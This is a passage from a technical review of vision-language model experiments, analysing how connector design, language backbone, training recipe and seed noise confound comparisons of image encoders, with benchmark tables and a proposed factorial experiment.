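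*LLaVA-UHD v4* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found clearer differences between connector types. It compared a resampler with an MLP that merges neighbouring features, using SigLIP2 as the encoder and Qwen3 as the backbone. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks, and a compression of 4 means the connector cuts the number of tokens to a quarter.

| Compression | Training examples (millions) | Resampler | MLP | Lead of MLP |
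|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 65.51 | 69.10 | 3.59 |
| 4 | 8 | 64.80 | 71.73 | 6.93 |
| 16 | 4 | 65.87 | 66.64 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 8 | 67.66 | 68.84 | 1.18 |
| 16 | 16 | 70.39 | 70.81 | 0.42 |

The MLP scores higher in every comparison, but its lead depends heavily on compression. The resampler did worse with four times as many visual tokens, so a shortage of tokens cannot explain its lower scores. Fang and colleagues point out that the MLP keeps neighbouring parts of the image together, whereas the resampler has to learn the layout. They also suggest that the gap narrows with more data, but at a compression of 16 it narrowed only between 8 and 16 million examples, and at a compression of 4 it widened.

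*To Preserve or To Compress* (2024) likewise concludes that the best connector depends on the situation. Connectors that keep every visual token generally did best, but their advantage shrank as image resolution increased. Among connectors that reduce the number of tokens, average pooling and C-Abstractor beat the Q-Former, a resampler-like design, at every resolution. The ranking might change with more data, since the study used only 1.23 million training samples, while InstructBLIP, which uses a Q-Former, was trained on 130.2 million.

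*LLaVA-UHD v4* compared connectors on only one encoder, as did the test in *Perception Encoder* where an MLP beat a linear connector by 0.9 points. Neither comparison can show whether the connector's design changes which encoder wins.

Fang and colleagues used two encoders in another experiment, which compared feeding the encoder the whole image with dividing the image into slices. With 8 million training examples and a compression of 16, slicing raised SigLIP2's score from 68.9 to 70.6 and raised the score of MoonViT, an encoder trained on images at their original sizes, from 70.3 to 71.6. MoonViT's lead fell from 1.4 points to 1.0, an interaction of −0.4. Slicing is not a connector design, but the result shows that a change in how images reach the language backbone can help two encoders about equally.

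### How a small average can hide a large effect

A new connector can change the ranking of encoders if it affects some more than others, and its average effect does not show those differences. Adding a third connector layer cost ViTDet-B 15.48 points on localization and gained ViTDet-H 12.02. The average change for the two was a loss of only 1.73 points, but ViTDet-H gained 27.50 points relative to ViTDet-B.

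Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla tested both connectors in 12 settings with a single encoder, counting the detection-trained VMamba encoders once for each image size. The median change in localization was a gain of 1.24 points. Eight settings changed by at most 2.40 points, and the other four ranged from a loss of 15.48 to a gain of 31.53. The three settings that combined DINOv2 with CLIP or SigLIP gained even more, from 35.66 to 48.99 points. Researchers who tested only the three VMamba encoders without detection training would have found an average gain of 1.06 points and might have concluded that the third layer was unimportant.

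Adding the third layer made little difference for the three VMamba encoders without detection training, but the researchers did not try it with the ViT, MaxViT or MambaVision encoders in the matched comparison. Several of those scored as low on localization as the collapsed ViTDet-L. If a larger connector raised their scores as it raised ViTDet-L's, much of VMamba's lead on localization could disappear. Their scores might equally be low because their features contain little spatial information, and further runs would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

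Averaging over benchmarks can hide a connector's effect in the same way. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla weight each benchmark by its number of questions, so localization makes up only about 13% of their overall score. ViTDet-H gains 12.02 points on localization but 3.48 overall. The eight benchmarks in the MM1 connector comparison test captioning and question answering, and those in *LLaVA-UHD v4* cover mathematics, documents and general questions, among other subjects. Neither set includes a benchmark for predicting an object's coordinates, the task on which the third layer made the most difference.

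## What changes along with the language backbone

In an encoder comparison, every candidate feeds the same language backbone, so all the models start with the same knowledge and the same way of answering. Swapping the backbone changes both, and several other things usually change too:

- The width of the backbone's input vectors determines the connector's size. Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and the LLaMA models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all use 4096 numbers, so swaps among them leave the connector the same size. Qwen2-7B uses 3584, which makes its connector about a fifth smaller.
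- The tokenizer splits text into word pieces. Vicuna inherits its tokenizer from Llama-2, while LLaMA-3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, four times as many.
- The chat template is the fixed wording around each question and answer. Karamcheti and colleagues gave Vicuna a system prompt and a label for each speaker, but gave Llama-2 only a short label before each input and output.
- The most suitable learning rate may differ. Karamcheti and colleagues, Cocchi and colleagues and *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* all used the same rates for every backbone.
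- Some backbones have already had instruction tuning on text, while base models have only learned to continue text.

A swap between model families can't hold all of these fixed. Comparing a base model with its tuned version comes closest. Vicuna v1.5, for example, is Llama-2 fine-tuned on conversations, so the two have the same width and tokenizer and differ only in tuning and chat template.

### Base models and their tuned versions

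Karamcheti and colleagues found no significant difference between Vicuna and Llama-2 (p = 0.34854). Averaged over the 12 benchmarks, Llama-2 leads by 1.2 points at 7 billion parameters and Vicuna by 0.4 at 13 billion. Most of each lead comes from the benchmark on spatial relations, where the 7B Vicuna model scored no better than one that always gives the same answer. Without that benchmark, the two backbones are within 0.3 points of each other at both sizes. The team also thought the Vicuna models were wordier and more likely to describe things not in the image, but they based this on examples and did not count such errors.

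These runs had no alignment stage, and that may have affected the result. The fine-grained study trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2-7B with and without the stage:

| Encoder | Alignment stage | Fine-grained: base | Fine-grained: tuned | General: base | General: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 61.4 | 59.7 | 48.6 | 48.4 |
| DFN-CLIP | No | 66.8 | 61.7 | 46.0 | 43.4 |
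| CLIP | Yes | 63.0 | 63.2 | 48.3 | 49.9 |
| DFN-CLIP | Yes | 68.0 | 70.2 | 49.5 | 50.9 |

The base version scores higher in all four comparisons without an alignment stage and lower in all four with one. Two of the gaps are only 0.2 points, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. An untrained connector may feed the backbone meaningless vectors at first, causing large weight updates that overwrite some of the earlier tuning. Nobody has tested this, but if true, it would also mean that Prismatic's recipe put Vicuna at a disadvantage.

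Cocchi and colleagues compared LLaMA-3.1-8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. The distilled version did worse on 11 of 13 benchmark scores, tied on one and did better on one. The LLaVA-1.5 instruction data may partly explain this, because many of its questions ask for a single word, a short phrase or the letter of an option, which gives a reasoning model no chance to reason. The largest loss was 11.1 points on the English version of MMBench, but the loss on the Chinese version was only 1.4 points. This difference suggests that the distilled model often answered the English questions in the wrong format, rather than that it understood the images less well.

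### Does a better language model help?

Studies disagree about whether a better language model makes a better vision-language model. *Back to the Barn with LLAMAs* (Horawalavithana, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) compared three generations of Meta's LLaMA models and found that newer ones did not consistently do better. Other studies report large gains. The Prismatic figure in this table is the unweighted average of its 12 benchmarks.

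| Study | Old backbone | New backbone | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karamcheti and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | +1.2 |
| Laurençon and colleagues | LLaMA-1-7B | Mistral-7B | +5.1 |
| Fine-grained study | Vicuna-7B | Qwen2-7B | +7.5 fine-grained, +7.4 general |
| Cocchi and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.5 to +11.7, depending on the benchmark |
| Horawalavithana and colleagues | LLaMA-1-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | −3.4 to +3.8 on three tasks, +76.5 on a fourth |

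Karamcheti and colleagues obtained p = 0.03097 for Mistral against Llama-2. They required a value below 0.01, so they did not judge Mistral significantly better, but the result would have passed the more common threshold of 0.05. Mistral's small average gain combines a 5.3-point gain on the four benchmarks that require locating objects with a 0.9-point loss on the other eight.

The team suggests that Mistral's skill at coding and mathematics may help it write coordinates. Another possible explanation is that Mistral learns the coordinate format faster. With Vicuna, a second pass through the training data raised the RefCOCO score from 64.1 to 71.2, almost the same as Mistral's score after one pass. The team did not train a Mistral model for two passes, so the study cannot show whether Mistral would keep its lead with longer training.

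Laurençon and colleagues saw a larger gain from Mistral, from 62.5 to 67.6, but they compared it with a weaker model, LLaMA-1-7B. That model scores 35.1% on MMLU, a text-only exam with four options per question, while Mistral scores 60.1%. Llama-2 scores between them, so Prismatic had a smaller difference in language ability to detect.

Benchmark choice does not seem to explain the rest. Both studies used VQAv2 and TextVQA, and in Prismatic, Mistral and Llama-2 scored within 1 point of each other on both. The training and the prompts differed more. Laurençon and colleagues tested their models after 6,000 training steps, with four worked examples before each question, so the backbone had to infer the task from the prompt. Karamcheti and colleagues trained on data that included 224,000 visual questions, some from VQAv2's own training set. Such training teaches even a weaker backbone what kind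 of answer to give, which probably narrows the gap.

### From Vicuna to Qwen2 under six recipes

The fine-grained study made the same backbone swap with two encoders and three choices of alignment data, giving six estimates of the gain.

| Encoder | Alignment captions | Gain, fine-grained | Gain, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| DFN-CLIP | None | 13.9 | 7.8 |
| CLIP | LLaVA | 5.1 | 7.1 |
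| DFN-CLIP | LLaVA | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| CLIP | PixMo | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| DFN-CLIP | PixMo | 7.8 | 6.0 |

Qwen2 wins every comparison, so the recipe affects the size of the effect but not its direction. On fine-grained recognition, the average gain is about 11 points without an alignment stage and 5.6 with one. Because omitting the stage made Qwen2's advantage larger, Prismatic's lack of one is unlikely to explain why Mistral gained so little there.

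The ranking of two backbones can be less stable when both are strong. Gröger and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 performed better than LLaMA 3.1 with an alignment stage and worse without one. The gap between Vicuna and Qwen2 may be too wide for the training recipe to reverse their ranking.

In the fine-grained study, switching from Vicuna to Qwen2 had uneven effects across datasets, although the study concludes that a better language model improves all benchmark scores equally. Averaged over the six comparisons, the switch added 13.4 points on pets, 12.5 on food and 5.1 on ImageNet, but lowered the flowers score by 1.1. All the models answered in the right format, so the study attributes the gains to better knowledge of the options. That would fit the uneven results if Qwen2 has better knowledge than Vicuna of dog breeds and dishes but not of flowers.

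Two other studies are harder to generalise from. *Show and Guide* (2024) trained a system for guiding people through step-by-step tasks with eight backbones and found surprisingly small differences, except that the older OPT model gave poor answers. The *Zamba2-VL Technical Report* (2026) kept the encoder fixed and compared Llama models with Zamba2, a family that combines state-space layers with attention. Llama led by 5.5 points at about 1 billion parameters and by 11 at about 3 billion, while the largest models, with 7 and 8 billion, were nearly level. Three sizes are not enough to establish the report's conclusion that the gap closes with scale, especially since the gap doubled between the first two.

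### Three generations of LLaMA

Horawalavithana and colleagues wanted to avoid comparing models from different developers, so they used only LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3.1. They began with the same CLIP encoder each time and trained in two stages. The first used captions of scientific figures, and the second adapted the models to three sets of questions:

- ScienceQA has multiple-choice science questions, some of which come with background text.
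- VQA-Scene has yes/no questions about everyday scenes, chosen so that the wording alone reveals little about the answer.
- Seismic asks for descriptions of seismic events from images, including their latitude and longitude.

| Score (%) | LLaMA-1 | LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 71.8 | 68.4 |
| VQA-Scene | 61.8 | 65.6 |
| Seismic, text | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| Seismic, coordinates | 0.0 | 76.5 |

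The researchers argue that their controlled design isolates the effect of the backbone better than earlier studies did. However, the first stage trained the encoder as well as the connector and the backbone, so each language model was paired with a differently modified CLIP. The researchers also label only LLaMA-3.1 as an Instruct model, so switching to it introduced both newer pretraining and prior instruction tuning.

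This matters most for the coordinates. The LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 models scored zero because they wrote the names of cities and states instead of numbers, so the jump with LLaMA-3.1 mainly shows that the newest model could produce coordinates at all. The researchers suggest that it did better because of its wider training data, larger vocabulary or better instruction following, but the experiment cannot separate these causes. The scoring is also lenient. A prediction loses credit in proportion to its distance from the right place, up to 5,000 kilometres, so a score of 76.5% corresponds to an average error of almost 1,200 kilometres.

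The changes on the other tasks are small enough to require a check against sampling error. When two models answer the same n questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√[(s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂) / n]

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two models' scores on single questions and r is the correlation between those scores. On ScienceQA, with 2,017 questions and r = 0.526, this gives about 1.0 point, so the loss of 3.4 is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. On VQA-Scene, with 1,000 questions and r = −0.266, it gives about 2.4 points, and the gain of 3.8 is much less certain. Neither figure covers the variation between training runs.

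The negative correlation on VQA-Scene is odd because it means LLaMA-3.1 tended to fail where LLaMA-1 succeeded. Horawalavithana and colleagues suggest that the newer model processes visual information differently. A simpler possibility is that one model tends to answer "yes" and the other "no". In the first eight examples in the paper's appendix, the LLaMA-1 model answers "yes" seven times and the LLaMA-3.1 model answers "no" six times. Counting the answers to all 1,000 questions would show whether this pattern holds.

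### Questions a language model can answer without the image

A better backbone can raise a benchmark score without making any better use of the image. Let S be a model's score with the image and T its score on the same questions without it. If backbone B replaces backbone A, the gain splits into two parts:

S_B − S_A = (T_B − T_A) + [(S_B − T_B) − (S_A − T_A)]

When the language backbone is swapped, the change in a model's benchmark score is the sum of the change in its text-only score and the change in how much the image helps. Suppose that with backbone A the model scores 35 with images and 30 without, and with backbone B it scores 45 and 41. The score with images rises by 10 points, but the text-only score rises by 11 and the benefit of the image falls from 5 points to 4.

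The text-only part can be very large. Even without the images, the frozen GLM-5.2 backbone answered more than 60% of MMMU questions correctly.

Results from Cocchi and colleagues suggest that such questions account for much of the benefit of newer backbones. The table compares their LLaMA-3.1 model with the released LLaVA-1.5, which uses Vicuna-7B with the same encoder and hyperparameters.

| Benchmark | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gain |
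|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 69.0 | 76.3 | 7.3 |
| AI2D | 56.4 | 61.8 | 5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 39.4 | 5.2 |
| GQA | 62.4 | 63.6 | 1.2 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 | 58.4 | 0.2 |
| POPE | 85.6 | 85.1 | −0.5 |

The three benchmarks with the largest gains are among the four on which *Cambrian-1* found that removing the images lowered scores by less than 5 points on average. The newer backbone made little difference on questions about scenes, text in images and whether objects are present. A study's choice of benchmarks can therefore largely determine whether a better language model appears to help.

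The ScienceQA result is the opposite of what Horawalavithana and colleagues found, probably because of how they trained their models. They fine-tuned each model on ScienceQA, so even the oldest backbone could learn the material and the answer format. Cocchi and colleagues trained their models on the LLaVA-1.5 instruction data, which do not include ScienceQA, so those models depended more on what the backbone already knew.

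Text-only answering does not explain every gain. In the fine-grained study, Qwen2's largest average gain on a general benchmark was 8.2 points, on MMStar, whose designers selected questions that require the image. Similarly, if a question asks only what is in the photo, a model cannot tell from the text whether the dog is a pug or a boxer. Knowing what a breed's name refers to is still language knowledge, but it helps only when the encoder and connector supply enough visual detail. Measuring T for both backbones would show how much of a gain came from text alone.

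### Effects that average scores miss

Backbones also differ in safety, and this difference can depend on the training data. LLaVA-1.5's instruction data include 40,000 text-only conversations between ChatGPT and its users. Many contain offensive or unsafe requests, which ChatGPT declined. Karamcheti and colleagues retrained the Vicuna and Llama-2 models without these conversations and found no significant change in benchmark performance (p = 0.13655).

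They then gave the models openly offensive prompts. The conversations mattered most for models built on base backbones, and without them the Llama-2 model produced racist text. Vicuna had already been trained on similar conversations before it was connected to an encoder, so it started with some safeguards. A developer who replaced Vicuna with Llama-2 and left out the text-only data could lose those safeguards without seeing any sign of it in the average score.

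This is an interaction between the data and the backbone, but the team did not measure its size. They describe their probing as cursory and rely on examples. Measuring the interaction would require comparing refusal rates for both backbones, with and without the conversations.

Removing the conversations also clearly lowered scores on one benchmark, VizWiz, which includes questions that cannot be answered from the photo. Scores fell by 9.5 points with Vicuna and 12.4 with Llama-2. The conversations may have taught both models to say when they cannot answer. The two backbones responded similarly here, unlike in the safety tests.

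Changing the backbone can also change the language of the reply. *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?* (2024) measured how much adding an image reduced the share of replies in the user's language. Replacing Vicuna with the Chinese model Yi shrank this drop by 17 percentage points for Chinese questions, and replacing it with the German model Leo shrank it by 7 points for German questions. But switching the training data to the target language increased the drop, by 16 and 37 points respectively. The regression behind these figures assumes that the effects of backbone and data are additive, so it cannot show whether the data affected some backbones more than others.

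### Carrying the connector over

Reusing a trained connector has not removed the confound, because every method so far still involves some new training. *VPGTrans* reports that the part of a model that produces visual tokens can move between language models under most conditions, with less training data than starting afresh and sometimes with better results. It also introduces two new models built this way, VL-LLaMA and VL-Vicuna. But the converted connector still has to be trained for the new backbone. Later methods have the same limitation, since Liao and colleagues repeated instruction tuning and Lee and colleagues trained their converted connector further.

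Reusing a trained connector can give a faster start, which is useful to a developer who only wants to upgrade a working product. In a comparison of backbones, however, it may favour the candidate most similar to the backbone the connector was trained with. A connector trained with Vicuna would probably suit Llama-2 better than Qwen2, because Vicuna was fine-tuned from Llama-2. Starting every candidate with a randomly initialised connector avoids this bias, although some backbones may still need longer training than others. Researchers who prefer to transfer a connector could repeat the comparison with connectors from several source models and check whether the ranking stays the same.

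## Can scores be divided among encoder, language backbone and connector?

When a new vision-language model has both a better encoder and a better language backbone than the old one, a single comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from each. Researchers need to see how each part does in other combinations. A factorial design trains a model for every combination of the candidates, so four encoders and three backbones require 12 models. Analysis of variance, the usual method for such a table, writes the score of encoder i with backbone j as a sum:

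S_ij = mean + encoder_i + backbone_j + interaction_ij + error_ij

The mean is the average of all the scores. The term encoder_i is the number of points by which models with encoder i beat that average, and backbone_j is the same for backbone j. Both can be negative. The interaction is what a particular pair gains or loses beyond these two effects, and the error is random variation between runs. The formula has no term for the connector, although every model in the table contains one.

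### Sums of squares and shares

To measure how much the scores vary, the method squares their distances from the mean and adds them up. With I encoders, J backbones and one model per pair, the total splits into three parts:

- Total = Σ (S_ij − mean)², added over all the models
- Encoder part = J × Σ (encoder_i)²
- Backbone part = I × Σ (backbone_j)²
- Remainder = total − encoder part − backbone part

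A share of variance is one of these parts divided by the total. It describes the differences between the scores in one table, not how much a model depends on a component. If all the candidate encoders were equally good, the encoder's share would be zero, even though none of the models could process images without one.

To estimate an interaction, the design must include pairs in which both the encoder and the backbone differ from the baseline. Karamcheti and colleagues changed one thing at a time when comparing encoders, language backbones and data. With four encoders and three backbones, that approach gives six models: the baseline, three with another encoder and two with another backbone. The formula without its last two terms already has six adjustable numbers (the mean, three for the encoders and two for the backbones), so it fits any six scores exactly and leaves no data for estimating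 an interaction. The main text of Prismatic reports p-values for individual choices but no variance shares.

### Every pair has its own connector

Analysis of variance can't treat the trained connector as a third factor, because that would require testing the same trained connector in every pair, and one trained for CLIP and Vicuna does not work between SigLIP and Qwen2. In statistical terms, trained connectors are nested within pairs. The connector's design can be a factor, since any pair can use a two-layer or a three-layer MLP. The changed order of the ViTDet encoders shows that this choice can interact with the encoder.

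Let B_ij be the highest average score that any available recipe gives the pair, and d_ij the number of points by which the chosen recipe falls short of it. A single run then gives

S_ij = B_ij − d_ij + error_ij

A score of 57 could come from an encoder-backbone pair that is capable of 60 but has a poorly fitted connector that lowers the score by 3 points. It could also come from a well-fitted pair whose best score is 57, or from a pair capable of 56 that had a lucky run. With one run per pair, the remainder after accounting for the encoder and backbone separately is a single number that combines their interaction, the connector's fit and seed noise.

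Repeating runs with new seeds separates the noise from B_ij and d_ij, because the noise averages out while the other two stay the same. Repeated runs can't separate B_ij from d_ij, so researchers also have to vary the recipe and see whether some pairs improve more than others.

The encoder term can also include some of the effect of how well the connector was trained. If the shared learning rate lowers one encoder's scores by 3 points with every backbone, the analysis lowers that encoder's term and leaves the remainder unchanged. A small remainder therefore doesn't show that the connectors were trained well, and adding more backbones to the table would not reveal the problem.

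### A grid of 210 models

Yang and colleagues trained the largest grid of this kind to test RAVEL, pairing 70 encoder configurations with three language backbones. A configuration is an encoder at a particular image size, so one encoder can appear several times. They trained a separate two-layer MLP connector for each of the 210 pairs, using LLaVA-1.5's two training stages and data, and kept the encoder frozen. The connector's learning rate was 0.001 in the alignment stage and 0.0001 in instruction tuning, where the language backbone's was 0.00001.

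The recipe is the same for every encoder except for the layer that features are taken from, which is the second-to-last for encoders trained with language and the last for those trained on images alone. If one of these choices suits its encoders better than the other, the measured encoder effect includes that difference.

The team trained each pair once. The seeds it reports for the benchmark scores and the predictors only select data, such as the sample of up to 1,000 questions that every model answers on each of the 11 benchmarks. The grid therefore doesn't directly measure how much a score would change if the team trained the same pair again.

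Six configurations, all versions of SigLIP2, are among the ten best with all three backbones, but some others change rank a lot. The table gives each encoder's rank among the 70 with each backbone, and its score on the reading benchmark TextVQA. MetaCLIP 2 is a CLIP-style encoder, and PE-Lang is the version of Perception Encoder that its developers trained further with a language model.

| Encoder | Rank: Qwen2.5 | Rank: Qwen3 | Rank: SmolLM2 | TextVQA: Qwen2.5 | TextVQA: Qwen3 | TextVQA: SmolLM2 |
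|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 ViT-L, 384 pixels | 8 | 3 | 2 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 39.3 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L, 512 pixels | 3 | 44 | 37 | 45.5 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 19 | 14 | 19 | 32.6 | 32.9 | 25.0 |
| MetaCLIP 2 ViT-L | 20 | 36 | 15 | 32.1 | 12.0 | 28.9 |
| PE-Lang ViT-L | 29 | 38 | 9 | 22.3 | 12.5 | 36.9 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 41 | 55 | 28 | 10.8 | 9.1 | 9.8 |

DINOv2 performs poorly at reading text with every backbone, so its features probably contain little information about written text that this recipe can use. SigLIP2 at 512 pixels, MetaCLIP 2 and PE-Lang each perform reasonably well with at least one backbone and almost as poorly as DINOv2 with another. Because their frozen features are the same in both cases, the failure must come from the connector, the backbone or their joint training.

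SigLIP2 at 512 pixels failed with both SmolLM2 and Qwen3, two of the three runs, which makes bad luck alone a less likely explanation. Large images can't be the whole explanation either, because the smaller SigLIP2 ViT-B scores lowest at the middle size when paired with Qwen3. Its average over the 11 benchmarks is 46.9 at 256 pixels, 42.5 at 384 and 48.5 at 512. Repeating these few pairings with a second seed and a second learning rate would show whether the backbones differ in what they can use or whether some of the models trained badly.

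### Shares from twelve of the scores

Yang and colleagues do not divide up the variance, so the shares below are new calculations from their published averages. The example uses four ViT-L encoders, each with all three backbones.

| Encoder | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | SmolLM2 | Encoder mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, 384 pixels | 53.01 | 52.56 | 45.86 | 50.48 |
| CLIP, 224 pixels | 49.76 | 47.83 | 40.51 | 46.03 |
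| MetaCLIP, 224 pixels | 48.78 | 46.08 | 40.68 | 45.18 |
| DINOv2 | 43.08 | 36.27 | 37.48 | 38.94 |
| Backbone mean | 48.66 | 45.69 | 41.13 | 45.16 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean, 45.16, from each encoder mean. The encoder effects are +5.32, +0.88, +0.02 and −6.22. Their squares add up to 67.68, and multiplying by the three backbones gives an encoder part of 203.0.
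2. Do the same with the backbone means. The effects are +3.50, +0.53 and −4.03. Their squares add up to 28.73, and multiplying by the four encoders gives a backbone part of 114.9.
3. Square the distance of each of the 12 scores from 45.16 and add them up. The total is 343.1.
4. Subtract the first two parts from the total, which leaves a remainder of 25.2.

The encoder's share is 203.0 / 343.1 = 59.2%, the backbone's is 33.5% and the remainder is 7.3%. About two thirds of the remainder comes from DINOv2, which scores 3.2 points lower with Qwen3 and 2.6 points higher with SmolLM2 than the two main effects predict.

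It would be tempting to report that encoders matter almost twice as much as language backbones. But the shares change completely with small changes to the list of encoders:

| Encoders in the table | Encoder share | Backbone share | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four above | 59.2% | 33.5% | 7.3% |
| Without DINOv2 | 29.9% | 68.7% | 1.4% |
| The four above, but SigLIP2 at 512 pixels | 22.8% | 56.2% | 21.1% |

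Leaving out DINOv2 halves the encoder's share, because the three remaining encoders are more alike. The backbone's share would also shrink if the backbones were more alike. All three backbones have between 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, and adding a much larger one would probably increase the backbone's share.

The last row's results have a different cause, which is the two models that read so badly. The row contains the same four encoder families as the first row, with larger images for one of them, but the remainder is almost three times as large and the backbone now accounts for more than the encoder. If those two models merely trained badly, two bad runs out of 12 have changed which component appears to matter most.

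The remainder in the original table has (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom, the number of independent values left after fitting the main effects. If the remainder were all seed noise, the standard deviation between runs would be about √(25.2 / 6) = 2.0 points. If the actual standard deviation is 0.3 points, noise would account for only about 2% of the remainder, and if it is 1 point, about 24%. So most of the remainder is probably real interaction or connector fit, unless runs are much noisier than that or occasionally fail outright.

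### How much does a score change with the seed?

*Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (Liu and Wu, 2026) provides one of the few published measurements for a 7-billion-parameter model. To save computation, Liu and Wu took visual tokens out of the middle of the language backbone. Their design sends the tokens through one added transformer block with 202 million parameters and returns them to the text at the last layer. They trained only this block, on the LLaVA-1.5 instruction data, with three seeds.

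The reported standard deviations range from 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Accuracies in the main table vary by at most 0.7 points, with the largest variation on the Chinese version of MMBench. The average over several benchmarks varies less because some of the ups and downs cancel. Calculated from the individual runs, the standard deviation of the six-benchmark average is about 0.3 points for this design and 0.2 for a related one.

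If each run varies by 0.3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.3 = 0.42, and chance alone will often produce differences of up to 0.8 points. Here is how some of the encoder gaps compare:

| Comparison | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| Best encoder against runner-up with SmolLM2, Yang and colleagues | 0.07 |
| Best encoder against runner-up with Qwen3 or Qwen2.5, Yang and colleagues | 0.5 |
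| SigLIP against CLIP, average of 12 benchmarks, Karamcheti and colleagues | 0.9 |
| CLIP against DINOv2, average of 12 benchmarks, Karamcheti and colleagues | 14.4 |

The first two gaps are well within the noise and the third is barely outside it. The last is safe by any estimate.

The noise in a component swap is probably larger than 0.3 points. Because of a configuration error, the seed in Liu and Wu's code changed the starting weights but not the order of the training data, so they call their figures a lower bound. Their experiment also kept the connector, encoder and backbone frozen, whereas a swap trains a new connector from random weights and usually trains the backbone too. Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the measured value to six times it.

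Experiments that did train new connectors give some hint of how much scores vary with retraining. On POPE, the standard deviation was 0.1 to 0.2 points in Liu and Wu's runs, but Kuhn and colleagues found about 2.5 points with Llama-1B. Their figure may be unusually high because they used a smaller language backbone and trained on a separate, smaller set of questions for each benchmark. Gröger and colleagues' repeated scores for LLaMA and CLIP differ by 0.5 and 1.0 points. If only the seed changed, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 points for an average over 16 benchmarks.

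Text-only studies suggest that the noise also depends heavily on the benchmark. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five seeds and reported a variance of 18.22 on its least stable task. If the unit is squared percentage points, the standard deviation is 4.3 points. No seed did better than the others across tasks. Giving every candidate the same seed may therefore not cancel the noise, since a seed that suits one encoder may not suit another.

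Published error bars usually cover only the choice of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice as large as the variance from sampling questions. Including both would triple the variance and make an error bar √3, or about 1.7, times as wide, so the ±0.6 points that Gröger and colleagues report would become about ±1.0. The ratio comes from fine-tuning a text model, so it is only a rough guide to vision-language models.

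### An experiment with 24 runs

The smallest design that separates the noise and tests the connector's fit has two encoders, two language backbones, two recipes and three seeds, or 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 runs. CLIP and SigLIP would be good encoders, with Vicuna-7B and Qwen2-7B as backbones. Only one recipe would include an alignment stage, because leaving it out has already reversed the ranking of these two encoders with Vicuna. Using versions with 14-pixel patches and 224-pixel images, each encoder would supply 256 visual tokens. The seed should change the connector's starting weights and the order of the data.

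Part of this experiment exists already, in the general scores of CLIP and DFN-CLIP from *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*. The eight scores with Vicuna and Qwen2, without an alignment stage and with one on LLaVA's captions, give these effects:

- Switching from Vicuna to Qwen2 adds 8.1 points on average.
- Switching from CLIP to DFN-CLIP costs 0.6 points on average.
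- DFN-CLIP's lead over CLIP is 0.3 points lower with Qwen2 than with Vicuna, averaged over the two recipes.
- The same lead is 2.6 points higher with an alignment stage than without one, averaged over the two backbones.

The encoder's result therefore depended much more on the recipe than on the backbone. A factorial table that used only one of the two recipes would not have shown this. But the study trained each combination only once. The 2.6 points are about three standard errors if the standard deviation between runs is 0.6 points, and fewer than two if it is 1 point. The recipe also changed the lead by 2.5 points more with Qwen2 than with Vicuna, but this difference is even harder to distinguish from noise.

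Running each configuration with three seeds would provide an estimate of the noise and narrow the margins. Of the 23 degrees of freedom in the 24 runs, the main effects and interactions use seven, leaving 16 to estimate the noise. The table gives the expected 95% margins, in points, for two possible standard deviations between seeds.

| Effect | Runs compared | Standard deviation 0.3 | Standard deviation 1.0 |
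|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of encoder, backbone or recipe | 12 against 12 | ±0.3 | ±0.9 |
| Change in the encoder's lead between recipes, or between backbones | Four groups of 6 | ±0.5 | ±1.7 |
| Whether the recipe changes that lead more with one backbone than the other | Eight groups of 3 | ±1.0 | ±3.5 |

An effect as large as the 5.4-point swing between SigLIP and CLIP in Gröger and colleagues' results would be clear at either noise level if it appeared with both backbones. The experiment could also show how the recipe changes the gap between the backbones. The last effect in the table would remain uncertain if the noise were high.

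### Cost, and what the runs would leave open

The 24 runs would take under 24 × 9 × 8 = 1,728 GPU-hours at the Prismatic figure of under 9 hours on 8 A100 GPUs per model. The Prismatic figure is for a recipe without an alignment stage. Omitting that stage reduces compute by 20 to 25%, so a run that includes it would take up to 90 to 96 GPU-hours instead of 72. If half the runs include the stage, the upper limit for all 24 rises to between 1,944 and 2,016 GPU-hours. This is about a tenth of the compute Ding and colleagues used for their 31 subsets of encoders. Their runs all used one language backbone, so they could not show how encoders and backbones interact.

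The experiment would show how much the encoder's lead depends on how the connector was trained, which is enough to tell whether a fixed-recipe comparison of these encoders can be trusted. It would not show what percentage of the score is due to the connector. If one encoder did poorly under both recipes, the cause might be its features or a connector problem that both recipes share, such as a learning rate that is too high. Dropping the alignment stage also changes the starting point from which the language backbone adapts during instruction tuning, so an interaction between encoder and recipe would not prove that the connector alone was responsible.

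The best of two recipes would also be an unreliable estimate of the best-recipe effect. The same budget could allow three recipes with two seeds each, which would still leave 12 degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. That design is better for a developer who expects to tune the recipe, while two recipes with three seeds each are better for checking whether a small lead is real.

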